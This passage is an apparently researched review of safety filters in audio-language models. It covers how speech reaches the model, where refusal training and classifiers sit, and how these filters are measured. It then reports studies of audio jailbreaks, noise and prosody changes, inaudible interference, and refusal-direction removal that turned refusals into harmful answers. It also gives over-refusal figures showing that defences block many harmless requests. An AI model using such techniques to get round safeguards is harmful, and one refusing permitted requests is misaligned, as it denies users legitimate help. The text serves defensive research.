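# Safety filters in audio-language models and why altered but intelligible speech can defeat them

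## How audio-language models process speech and where their safety filters sit

An audio-language model is a language model that receives sound through an audio encoder (a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors) and answers in text or speech. Older voice assistants used a speech recogniser to turn the user's speech into text, and every later step used only that text. An audio-language model takes in the recording itself, so the speaker's tone and accent and any background noise also reach the network that produces the answer.

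A safety filter is any part of a system that stops harmful requests or harmful answers. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and many add separate classifiers that block what the training misses. Most of these filters were first built for text, but the same sentence can be spoken in many ways. Researchers have found models that refuse a harmful request in one recording and answer it in another, although people hear the same words in both. In its 2024 *GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI acknowledged that poor audio could weaken safety behaviour.

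### From sound wave to vectors

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient example because its design and code are public. A microphone records a spoken question as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the rate as 16,000 readings a second, so a ten-second question starts out as 160,000 numbers. At that rate the recording can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, which covers nearly everything a listener needs to follow speech.

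The software then cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 readings each) and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds gives about 1,000 windows. For each window a Fourier transform works out how much of each frequency the sound contains; the result is the short-time spectrum. A bank of 128 overlapping filters adds up the energy of neighbouring frequencies. The filters follow the mel scale, which is fine at low pitches and coarse at high ones, much like human hearing. Finally the software takes the logarithm, so that quiet sounds and loud ones end up in a comparable range. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out these steps for Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. In standard notation they amount to

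$$S(m,\tau)=\log \sum_f M_m(f)\,|X(f,\tau)|^2$$

where $X(f,\tau)$ is the Fourier transform of window $\tau$ at frequency $f$, and $M_m(f)$ is the weight that filter $m$ gives to that frequency. The outcome is the log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 128 rows and about 1,000 columns. Some information has already gone: the squaring removes the phase of each wave, and the filters blur frequencies that lie close together. Speech survives both losses well.

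The audio encoder reads this grid. Chu and colleagues did not build theirs from nothing but started from the encoder of Whisper-large-v3. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, had trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Two convolution layers slide along the grid, and the second moves two columns at a time, which turns 1,000 columns into 500 positions. A stack of transformer layers then lets each position draw on all the others. Qwen2-Audio adds a pooling layer that halves the count again. The source code of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, contains the exact length formula, and for 1,000 columns it gives

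$$\left\lfloor\tfrac{1000-1}{2}\right\rfloor+1=500,\qquad \left\lfloor\tfrac{500-2}{2}\right\rfloor+1=250.$$

So the ten-second question becomes 250 vectors, 25 for each second, and each covers about 40 milliseconds.

The encoder's output has plenty of room for information about the voice as well as the words. Whisper's large models use vectors of 1,280 numbers, so 250 vectors contain 320,000 numbers, twice as many as the waveform had. What the encoder keeps depends on its training, and Whisper's training rewarded accurate transcription.

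Next comes the connector, the layer or layers that map the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. In Qwen2-Audio it is a single linear layer: one matrix multiplication and one added constant. It widens each vector from 1,280 numbers to roughly 4,096, which takes about 5 million of the model's 8.2 billion parameters. The 250 results then go into the input sequence at the places where the vectors for typed words would otherwise stand. At an ordinary pace, ten seconds of English holds some 25 words, so the language model receives about ten vectors per word. From there it works as it does with text. Each layer updates the hidden state (the vector that the model holds for one position at one layer), and the last layer predicts the answer token by token, according to

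$$P_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)\big)$$

with $a$ the audio and $x_{<t}$ the text so far.

Newer models keep the same first steps but then compress the audio more. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sampling rate, window, hop and 128 bands, but one vector for every 160 milliseconds of audio. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives an intermediate figure for a small model with a multi-layer connector. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a different way to reach the same rate as Qwen3.5-Omni. The model's tokenizer replaces every 40-millisecond frame with 20 discrete tokens, which are entries from fixed codebooks, and a second network merges four frames into one input vector.

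| Model | Sound covered by one vector | Vectors per second | Ten-second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | 25 | 250 |
| LFM2-Audio | 80 ms | 12.5 | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 160 ms | 6.25 | 62 or 63 |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 160 ms, through discrete tokens | 6.25 | 62 or 63 |

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that representing speech as discrete tokens risks losing acoustic cues relevant to safety, while continuous vectors keep the nuances of a voice but give an attacker more to exploit. With continuous vectors, even a slight change to the recording shifts the model's input a little, whereas typed text can change only by whole characters.

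### Cascades and end-to-end models

In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and passes the transcript to a text model. An end-to-end model, such as Qwen2-Audio, has no separate transcription step. The cascade is the older design, and its safety advantage is that tone of voice and background noise can't affect the answer unless they change a word in the transcript. However, the text model also misses any emphasis, emotion or sarcasm in the voice, and it can't check the audio when the recogniser gets a word wrong.

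It is harder to tell what an end-to-end model discards, because a model can keep information without using it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared four end-to-end models with cascades and, where the weights were open, tried to give both sides the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When sorting news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from a transcript alone. Some of that disagreement may come from the language models and not from the handling of sound, because Billa built the matching cascade on Qwen2-7B, whereas Chu and colleagues name the older Qwen-7B as Qwen2-Audio's foundation.

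Billa also used linear probes, simple models fitted to hidden states to test what can be read from them. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes explained 92% of the variation in loudness at the first layer and 86% at the last. For pitch, the figure fell from 63% to 48%. So much of the information about the voice is still there at the last layer. But when Billa erased the directions in hidden-state space that predict the text, accuracy fell to zero on every task, while erasing as many random directions lowered accuracy by only a few points on news topics and sentiment. The models seem to form a kind of internal transcript and then answer from that.

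In Qwen2-Audio, the internal transcript is not cleanly separated from the voice. Erasing only the pitch and loudness directions also damaged the text that Billa could decode from the hidden states, which means that the words and the voice share some of the same space. In Ultravox, the same operation left the text nearly intact. Where the two overlap, a change of voice could plausibly disrupt how the language model interprets the words, making altered speech harder for it to process than for a cascade. However, results from two models on ordinary classification tasks are too limited to support a theory of safety failures.

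Noise hurt the end-to-end models more. With background chatter as loud as the speech, Billa's strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. However, that test used synthetic voices, and a cascade's advantage can disappear with natural speech. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) measured how often systems invent an answer to a question that the recording doesn't settle. With synthetic speech, the cascade did so 2.5% of the time and the end-to-end model 17.5%. With natural speech, the figures were 67.7% and 69.8%. The cascade lost its advantage because its speech recogniser made errors, such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario", and its accuracy on facts stated in the recording dropped from 100% to 72.3%. A lot of safety research uses synthetic speech,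 which makes the recogniser seem more reliable than it is with natural speech.

*VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants that can use tools, finds that cascades refuse harmful requests more consistently than end-to-end models. Even so, the best cascade refused only 59.56% of the harmful requests in English, and the best result in Indian languages was 47.08%. The cascades used language models ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Billa's work shows how easily a difference between language models can be mistaken for a difference between designs.

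### Where the safety filters sit

The innermost filter is usually the language model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers tend to attach the encoder and connector to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text, hoping the refusals carry over to speech. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether refusing spoken requests depends on this inherited filter. They paired each of 588 harmful spoken requests with a harmless one on the same subject and computed the direction in hidden-state space along which the two groups differ on average. They call it a refusal direction and interpret it as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm. They then removed it at one place at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured a refusal such as "I'm sorry" in its first output token.

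In Qwen2.5-Omni, a successor of Qwen2-Audio, the lean started at 6.85 on Foo and Lee's scale. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered it by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction at the connector changed it by only 0.013. Removing a direction computed only from typed requests had 99% of the effect on spoken ones. This is good evidence for inheritance, but Foo and Lee acknowledge some limits. Their harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones didn't. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79. They also tested only certain directions at the connector. And a changed first token doesn't guarantee a changed answer. The same kind of removal turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni but none in another model, DeSTA2.5. For altered speech, the most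 important limit is that every clip was a plain reading by a synthetic voice, so the study locates what refusal depends on when speech is easy to process.

Developers can also use recordings of harmful requests to train a model to refuse them. This takes more work because someone has to produce recordings that cover enough voices and conditions, and not every developer reports doing it. Chu and colleagues describe a final stage in which Qwen2-Audio learned from pairs of better and worse answers to audio. They list its aims as factuality and "adherence to desired behavior" and don't mention harmful spoken requests.

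Other filters sit outside the model, such as an input classifier that checks the request before the model answers. In a cascade, the classifier can read the transcript, so any text classifier will work. An end-to-end system has no transcript, so its operator must either run a separate speech recogniser or use a classifier that works on the audio, such as AudioGuard. If a separate recogniser interprets the speech differently from the model, the classifier may approve a request that differs from the one the model answers.

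An output classifier checks the answer instead, so it doesn't matter how the request sounded. But a voice model starts speaking long before its answer is complete. Qwen3.5-Omni can start 235 to 435 milliseconds after the request, according to its developers' theoretical figures, so a classifier must either delay the conversation or judge a sentence from its opening words. Input classifiers are beginning to face a similar problem. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by Uberti and Malkani, describes OpenAI's current voice system as one that listens and speaks at the same time, with no separate component to decide when the user has finished. An input classifier may therefore never have a finished request to check.

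Since none of these filters is reliable alone, operators stack them. If one filter misses a share $u_1$ of harmful requests and wrongly stops a share $o_1$ of harmless ones, and a second has shares $u_2$ and $o_2$, then with independent errors the pair misses $u_1u_2$ and wrongly stops $1-(1-o_1)(1-o_2)$. Two filters that each miss 20% and wrongly stop 5% would together miss 4% and wrongly stop just under 10%. But independent errors are unlikely in audio. VoiceShield, a classifier for spoken requests, and the encoder of Qwen2-Audio both build on Whisper. A recording that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other, and then the second filter adds false alarms but catches few additional harmful requests.

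### Measuring a safety filter

Two rates describe how well any of this works. Take $n$ harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $m$ harmless ones $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and write $M(x)$ for the system's answer to $x$. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses:

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\big(x_i,M(x_i)\big),\qquad O=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R\big(z_j,M(z_j)\big)$$

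Here $E$ is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, finds the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is 1 if the model refuses. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) define both in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, calling them attack success rate and benign refusal rate.

Imagine a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless recordings. One system gives harmful answers to 10 of the harmful recordings and refuses 5 of the harmless ones, so its unsafe-response rate is $U=0.10$ and its over-refusal rate is $O=0.05$. A second system refuses all 200 recordings, which gives it $U=0$ and $O=1$ and makes it useless. Comparing systems on $U$ alone would favor the second system over the first, while comparing them on $O$ alone would favor a third system with no safety filter.

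Defences that block more harmful requests can also make models refuse many more harmless ones. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of test requests. Without any added defence, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the plainly spoken harmful requests and to an average of 24.5% across five kinds of attack, some of which reword the request. They also refused 17.1% of the harmless requests. Adding VoiceShield lowered the attack average to 16.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 30.7%. A cautionary instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation, lowered the attack average to 6.4% but raised those refusals to 46.1%. JailbreakBench's harmless requests are deliberately close to harmful subjects, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but still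 some. When Chu and colleagues compared Qwen2-Audio with Gemini 1.5 on a general test of audio conversation, they had to leave out about a fifth of Gemini's samples because its safety system had interfered.

A model that can't make out a noisy recording will often give a useless answer, which lowers the unsafe-response rate $U$ even though no filter has worked. Text mostly avoids this problem. With audio, a lower $U$ indicates better safety only if the model still answers harmless questions in the same noise. A refusal rate, such as the one in *VoiceAgentBench*, is also not the same as $1-U$, because $1-U$ includes requests that the model neither refuses nor manages to fulfil.

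Reported failure rates also depend on the number of attempts. Some studies play several versions of each request and count a failure if any version draws a harmful answer. If each version draws one with probability $p$ and the versions are independent, the failure rate for $k$ versions is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that fails 7% of the time on one version would fail about 52% of the time on ten. The true figure is usually lower because versions of the same request aren't independent. Even so, these rates aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates.

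### Kinds of acoustic perturbation

An acoustic perturbation is any change to the sound of an utterance that leaves its words unchanged. The kind that seems mildest comes from ordinary conditions, such as traffic, an echoing kitchen, a cheap microphone or a bad phone line. These changes are unintended and common, and they add sound to the speech or remove part of it.

Manner of speaking changes the speech itself. An angry speaker raises pitch and loudness, a hurried one shortens the vowels, and one with a different accent shifts them. Of these properties, Billa tested pitch and loudness, and could still read both from the hidden states of Qwen2-Audio. Accent also raises a question of fairness, since a filter that depends on it treats people differently for the same sentence.

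Computed changes are small alterations to the audio, chosen to change a model's output while listeners notice little. For traffic noise, it makes sense to measure the average unsafe-response rate over typical recordings. Computed changes come from an adversary, who doesn't submit typical recordings, so they call for measuring the worst case. A defence that does well on average can give very little protection against them.

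Feng and colleagues classify alterations differently. They group added noise and echo with computed changes, as operations on the signal, and they group a switch to another language with accent and emotion. A translated request contains different words, so it isn't an acoustic perturbation by the definition above, and results that mix translation with accent can't isolate the effect of the sound. The definition also depends on whether listeners can still make out the same words in a heavily altered recording, and a speech recogniser's transcript is a poor substitute for asking them.

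## What human listeners and models each retain of altered speech

Human listeners can follow speech that has lost most of its original sound. Speech recognisers and audio-language models also tolerate a lot of damage, but not the same changes that people do. In some kinds of noise, the best recognisers now make fewer errors than people.

### Why damaged speech stays intelligible

Speech contains more cues than a listener needs to identify the words. A vowel produces several peaks of energy at different frequencies, and a consonant changes the vowels around it, so someone who misses the "b" at the end of "cab" may still identify it from the way the vowel ends. Hearing researchers have repeatedly shown how well people combine such cues. In their experiments, listeners hear two narrow frequency bands of speech from distant parts of the spectrum. They may identify fewer than 20% of the words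 in a sentence from either band alone, but can identify more than 80% from both together.

Noise interferes with speech mainly through masking, in which one sound makes another inaudible. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency and time, so a low engine rumble hides little of a hissed "s". Most everyday noise rises and falls, and listeners catch glimpses of the speech in the quieter moments. Because the cues in speech overlap so much, a few glimpses are often enough to understand it.

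Some sounds are inaudible even in a silent room because they lie below the hearing threshold, the lowest level at which a person can detect a sound. The threshold depends on frequency. People are most sensitive at a few thousand hertz, and by convention human hearing extends from about 20 to 20,000 hertz. A microphone can register a sound that nobody in the room hears, and some trace of that sound may survive in the spectrogram.

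Context also helps listeners understand altered speech. After "she spread butter on her", only a few words are likely, and a listener needs just enough sound to choose between them. Listeners therefore tend to score higher in experiments with predictable sentences than in experiments with isolated syllables. Relying on context also makes people mishear unexpected words.

### Classic experiments on reduced speech

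In 1950 the psychologists George Miller and J. C. R. Licklider tested how well people understand speech interrupted at regular intervals by silence or bursts of noise. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) describe the results in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*. Listeners do moderately badly when the interruptions are long enough to remove whole words. When the interruptions last about 10 to 100 milliseconds, listeners understand the speech well even with a substantial part of it missing, presumably because they still hear a piece of nearly every speech sound. Intelligibility therefore depends on the length of the gaps as well as the total amount of speech removed.

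In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), Remez and colleagues replaced a natural utterance with three pure tones that followed the changing resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. This removed the buzz of the voice and the pops and hisses of the consonants. Listeners could still identify the utterance, although it sounded unnatural. Whether such a recording is intelligible depends partly on what the listener has been led to expect. According to Haskins Laboratories' *Sinewave Synthesis*, people asked only to say what they heard reported "bad electronic music" or "radio interference". They began to hear words when the experimenters asked them to transcribe strange-sounding speech.

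In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (1995), Shannon, Zeng and colleagues kept the rhythm of speech and discarded most of its frequency detail. They split recordings into one to four broad frequency bands, measured each band's envelope (how its loudness rises and falls over time), and imposed that envelope on noise in the same band. Eight people with normal hearing identified 16 consonants and eight vowels, and repeated as many words as they could from sentences they heard once. With three bands, the listeners got about 90% of the words right. Two bands conveyed more than 90% of the information about voicing, which separates "b" from "p", and manner, which separates "b" from "m". Place of articulation, which separates "b" from "d", needed more bands.

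The 90% figure comes from trained listeners, not people hearing such speech for the first time. Shannon and colleagues trained them for a total of eight to ten hours, though without telling them which answers were correct. Scores with two bands also varied widely among listeners.

Researchers also disagreed about the explanation. Shannon and colleagues concluded that changes over time are nearly sufficient for recognising speech, while Loizou and Dorman argued that three or four bands may already give listeners reasonable frequency detail. Loizou and Dorman compared ordinary four-band speech with a version that assigned the envelopes to the bands in reverse order. This separates the two explanations because it keeps every envelope but puts it at the wrong frequency. They took the results as support for frequency detail. On either account, a person needs only a small part of what a spectrogram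 contains to recognise speech.

### How researchers measure intelligibility

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 on the recording's scale and the noise has one of 0.01. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the powers are 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, or 20 decibels. Most people would notice the noise but follow the speech easily. At 0 decibels, as in Billa's test with background chatter, the speech and noise have equal power, and at −10 decibels the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

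This ratio describes the recording and doesn't account for human hearing. A steady hiss and a second talker can have the same power but interfere with speech to very different degrees. A strong sound below 20 hertz would make the ratio very poor, although a listener might not notice it.

Word error rate measures what a person or a recogniser got wrong. With $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, and $N$ words actually spoken, it is

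$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

If a transcript of the eight-word sentence "do not turn off the kitchen heating tonight" omits "the", its word error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Omitting "not" instead gives the same rate but reverses the instruction. Insertions can push the rate above 100%, because a recogniser can output more words than the speaker said.

Objective scores such as STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimate intelligibility without listeners or transcripts. To compute STOI, a program splits a clean recording and its altered copy into frequency bands, compares their envelopes over short time segments, and averages the agreement into one number. This works well for added noise, where the clean recording is available and lines up with the noisy one. STOI is much less suitable for changes of speed or accent, because the two recordings no longer match moment by moment even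 if both are clear.

In a listening test, people write down or repeat what they hear, and researchers score the answers. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, ran one with 20 participants and 30 English recordings averaging 11 seconds. They added noise at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 decibels, and also passed the noisy recordings through five programs that try to clean up speech. Each participant transcribed three recordings from every condition and could replay them, but received the same sentence at most twice, to limit the help from memory.

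The cleaning programs made speech harder for listeners to understand, even though the objective score improved. ESTOI, an extended version of STOI, rose from 56.0% for the noisy recordings to between 71.0% and 74.2% for the cleaned ones. Listeners got 85.6% of the words right in the noisy recordings but only 69.0% to 81.2% in the cleaned ones.

### Where recognisers now match or beat people

In the 1990s, speech recognisers often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings. The best ones no longer do. De Oliveira and colleagues gave seven recognisers the same recordings that their participants had transcribed. They report word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, with negative values set to zero.

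| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | Speech in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

On clean speech, all of these systems score within three percentage points of the participants. In noise, QuartzNet loses 36 points, while Parakeet loses only two. Parakeet leads the participants by 1.9 points on clean speech and 9.4 points in noise. The participants probably made some memory or typing errors, since each recording held several loosely connected sentences, but those errors would also have occurred with clean speech, so they can't account for most of Parakeet's lead in noise. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the performance of Parakeet and Whisper in noise to large amounts of noisy training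 data and the models' ability to use linguistic context.

How well models recognize speech compared with human listeners depends on the kind of noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The large Whisper model beat the listeners in most conditions but only matched them in recorded pub noise. According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, people who couldn't make out a whole sentence wrote down fragments, while Whisper tended to fill the gaps with fluent but completely wrong content. The fluent error is worse for a safety filter because the transcript doesn't show that a word is missing.

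There is less evidence from other languages. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) tested human listeners and Whisper on 40 Arabic sentences played in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −10 decibels, human accuracy varied widely. Twenty listeners with typical hearing and sight got 60% of the words right, ten blind listeners got 85%, and ten listeners with hearing loss, tested without their hearing aids, got 25%. Whisper got 55%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the typical listeners across the noise levels.

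However, the size of the gap Aldholmi reports between people and Whisper is doubtful. At −10 decibels, the article's overall figures imply error rates of 40% for the typical listeners and 45% for Whisper. But its separate error rates for commands and questions average 25% for the listeners and 22.5% for Whisper, which would put Whisper slightly ahead. Half the sentences were commands and half were questions, so the two sets of figures can't both be right.

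Models outperform human listeners more clearly when several people talk at once. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) tested 40 speakers of Kannada or Hindi on mixed voices in their first language and in Indian English. The larger speech language models were significantly better than the listeners at extracting information from two or three simultaneous voices. People typically attend to one voice and miss much of what the others say. A model that processes all of them may act on words from a background conversation that its user missed.

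### Where people and networks diverge

Machines look worse on artificial distortions than on everyday noise. Adolfi and colleagues tested several kinds of neural network on the distortions used in the classic experiments, and on many of them the networks resembled people. For instance, when the researchers cut speech into short segments and played each one backwards, people understood it perfectly as long as the segments lasted no more than about 50 milliseconds, and the networks' accuracy followed a similar curve. Neither people nor networks needed practice with reversed speech.

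Similar curves don't prove that humans and models process speech in the same way. If the information in speech is concentrated at certain time scales, damage at those scales will hurt any system that uses it. Adolfi and colleagues make this point. They also compared the curves by eye, without calculating a single score for how well they matched.

With interruptions like Miller and Licklider's, the networks differed from one another and from people. A transformer that worked directly on the waveform came closest to the human pattern. All of the networks failed on repackaged speech, which the researchers made by speeding up a recording, dividing it into pieces and inserting silences between them. People find heavily sped-up speech hard to follow, but they recover much of it when the silences make up for the lost time. The networks did worse as the silences grew longer.

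One explanation is that the brain processes speech in rhythmic cycles and needs the pauses to keep up. Another is that the silences restore the spacing of the loudness changes that mark syllables. Adolfi and colleagues expect that more capacity or different training would not fix the failure and that networks would need a different design. That prediction needs testing on current models, because it is older than most of the systems in the table above and large-scale training has since improved recognition in noise more than one might have guessed.

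Older evidence also suggests that people understand noise-band speech better than models do. Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments*, gave such speech to Whisper base, a small model. With the fewest bands, it made almost two errors for every character spoken, which is possible only if it added a lot of text that nobody said. The model also struggled with sine-wave speech. But the researchers tested no human listeners, and Shannon and colleagues' participants had hours of practice, so we can't tell from the two results how large the gap would be in a fair comparison.

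In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences that affect people's perception but not a network's responses. For two networks trained to recognise words, they computed sounds, called model metamers, that produced nearly the same internal activity as a recording of a real word. Twenty people then listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle from a list of 793.

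When the researchers matched the activity at an early stage of the network, people could often recognise the word. When they matched it at a late stage, human recognition fell markedly, and the clips sounded like noise. The network still assigned these clips to the original word because each stage receives only the output of the stage before, so two sounds that produce the same activity at one stage also produce the same activity at every later stage.

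How well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. The ignored differences therefore seem to be largely peculiar to each network, and recognising words doesn't require ignoring them. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, made the metamers easier for people to recognise but didn't close the gap between people and the networks. These were small networks that chose one word from a list, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an audio encoder in a language model. A filter that reads only late vectors would still face the same difficulty, because it can't detect a difference that the earlier layers have removed.

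### Inaudible changes and changes that people discount

Two mismatches between human listeners and models can make a model respond differently to what a person would call the same request. In one, the listener hears no change, but the model's representation of the audio changes. In the other, the listener hears the change and ignores it, as people do with a hoarse voice or a bad phone line, but it changes the model's answer.

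Write $x$ for a plain recording and $x'$ for an altered one. Let $H(x)$ be what a person hears, including the voice and the background, $W(x)$ the words that the person reports, $h(x)$ the model's representation and $r(x)$ its decision to refuse or answer. Then the two cases are

$$\text{inaudible change:}\quad H(x')=H(x),\quad h(x')\neq h(x)$$

$$\text{discounted change:}\quad H(x')\neq H(x),\quad W(x')=W(x),\quad r(x')\neq r(x).$$

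Metamers are the reverse of an inaudible change: $h(x')$ nearly equals $h(x)$ while the listener hears something else entirely.

Interference below 20 hertz, the conventional lower limit of human hearing, is an example of an inaudible change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, asked people to rate its audibility from 1 to 7. Across 112 complete sets of responses, the mean rating was 1.33 for recordings with the interference and 1.17 for clean recordings, and the median was 1 for both. Two older kinds of computed interference had means of 3.75 and 3.92, so people could hear them rather easily.

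The same interference shifted the models' internal representations and lowered accuracy on ordinary audio tasks by as much as 67 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the models refused fewer harmful requests, and a useless answer doesn't count towards the unsafe-response rate. They also simulated what a microphone would receive instead of playing the interference in a room. Many headphones reproduce such low frequencies poorly, so the low ratings may partly reflect the participants' equipment. The study shows that a model's input can change drastically while listeners notice almost nothing. A hidden attack on refusals would require this, but the study isn't evidence that such an attack works.

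Discounted changes are harder to handle because the model should often register them. A voice assistant that can't tell a frightened caller from a calm one loses much of the benefit of taking in sound, so $h(x')$ may differ from $h(x)$ for good reason. Safety requires only that the model refuse a harmful request the same way in either voice. If a change is inaudible, the system can discard the extra sound or, as Zhang and colleagues propose, ask the user to repeat the request, and the user loses little. But discarding the emotion in a voice would remove something users want the model to respond to.

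People seem to disregard acoustic damage partly by recognising it as damage. *MRMAD* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models, tests whether they can distinguish kinds of acoustic degradation. Three audio experts scored about 99% on each of its three tasks, and three people without special training scored between 80.55% and 93.98%. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did substantially worse than the people. Six participants is a very small sample, and a system could in principle ignore an echo without being able to name it. Still, a model that confuses echo with distortion has less information for deciding which features of a recording belong to the speaker.

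### Why a transcript is a weak substitute for listeners

A study of altered harmful speech has to establish that people can still understand the words. Running the recordings through a speech recogniser is much cheaper than recruiting listeners, but a correct transcript does not by itself show that people can understand the speech.

The strongest evidence for using speech recognisers as a stand-in for human listeners comes from de Oliveira and colleagues. Across their seven conditions, the average accuracy of the Whisper models closely tracked human accuracy, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. For individual recordings, the correlations were only 0.82 to 0.87, and a correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variation unexplained. A recogniser may therefore be good enough to rank kinds of noise by difficulty, but safety tests assess individual requests, and a recogniser can't reliably show whether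 people would understand a particular one.

Parakeet's absolute scores also mislead. If Parakeet gets 95% of the words in noise and people get 86%, a researcher who relies on Parakeet will count some recordings as intelligible even though people would miss important words. A harmful answer to one of those recordings is still a safety failure, but the recording is closer to a hidden command, which a bystander or human moderator would miss, than to a clear request that a filter failed to block.

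Speech recognisers can also fail on speech that people understand, so filtering recordings by their transcripts can remove relevant cases. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) compared people with a wav2vec2 recogniser on 15 English sentences at various playback speeds. As the speech got faster, human and machine accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.99. When it got slower, the recogniser's accuracy dropped much more than people's. A study that discarded every recording with a bad transcript would exclude slow speech that people follow easily, so it couldn't show how models handle such speech.

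How much altered speech a machine retains can depend heavily on the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered speech. All had error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech, but four left out 26% to 32% of the whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. Results also varied between installations of the same recogniser. One installation of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 11.5% on the whispered recordings, while another had 42.9% because its speech detector had discarded part of the audio before it reached the model.

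Qwen2-Audio's encoder started out as Whisper's, so a correct transcript from Whisper mainly shows that an encoder closely related to the one being tested preserved the words. Researchers make the test even easier if they compare the transcript of the altered recording with the same recogniser's transcript of the clean one, instead of with the true text. De Oliveira and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by about two percentage points.

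Even an accurate count of the words a person heard may not capture what they understood in conversation. *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) asked people to recall what they had heard and found that they listened more selectively during a dialogue than when transcribing. Listeners may lose filler words but keep the one word that makes a request dangerous, and word error rate gives both the same weight.

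A listening test for a safety study needs people who haven't seen the requests. Researchers who check their own altered recordings already know the words, and sine-wave speech shows how strongly expectations can affect what someone hears. The participants should also transcribe clean recordings of other requests, so that ordinary mistakes aren't blamed on the alteration. Then they should say what the speaker was asking for, since a listener can get several words wrong and still understand the request, or get one word wrong and misunderstand it. Whether they may replay a recording depends on which listeners the study makes claims about, because a moderator reviewing a complaint can replay it, but someone standing next to a voice assistant hears the request once.

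## How much safety behaviour changes when the words stay the same

Researchers can measure how sound affects refusals by recording one harmful sentence in several ways and comparing the model's answers. Few studies change only the sound. Many also reword the request or wrap it in a story, so their results can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the wording. Qian and Li (2026) ran the cleanest test so far in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, where they kept the words fixed and changed only the delivery.

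### One sentence in six deliveries

Qian and Li took 100 harmful requests from standard text benchmarks and used a commercial speech synthesiser to produce each in six deliveries: neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. They dropped three requests because a transcript of the audio didn't match the text, one because of poor audio and one because it was a duplicate. They set every recording to the same loudness, so volume can't explain the results. Five deliveries share one synthetic voice, but the commanding delivery uses a different, male voice because the first couldn't go low enough.

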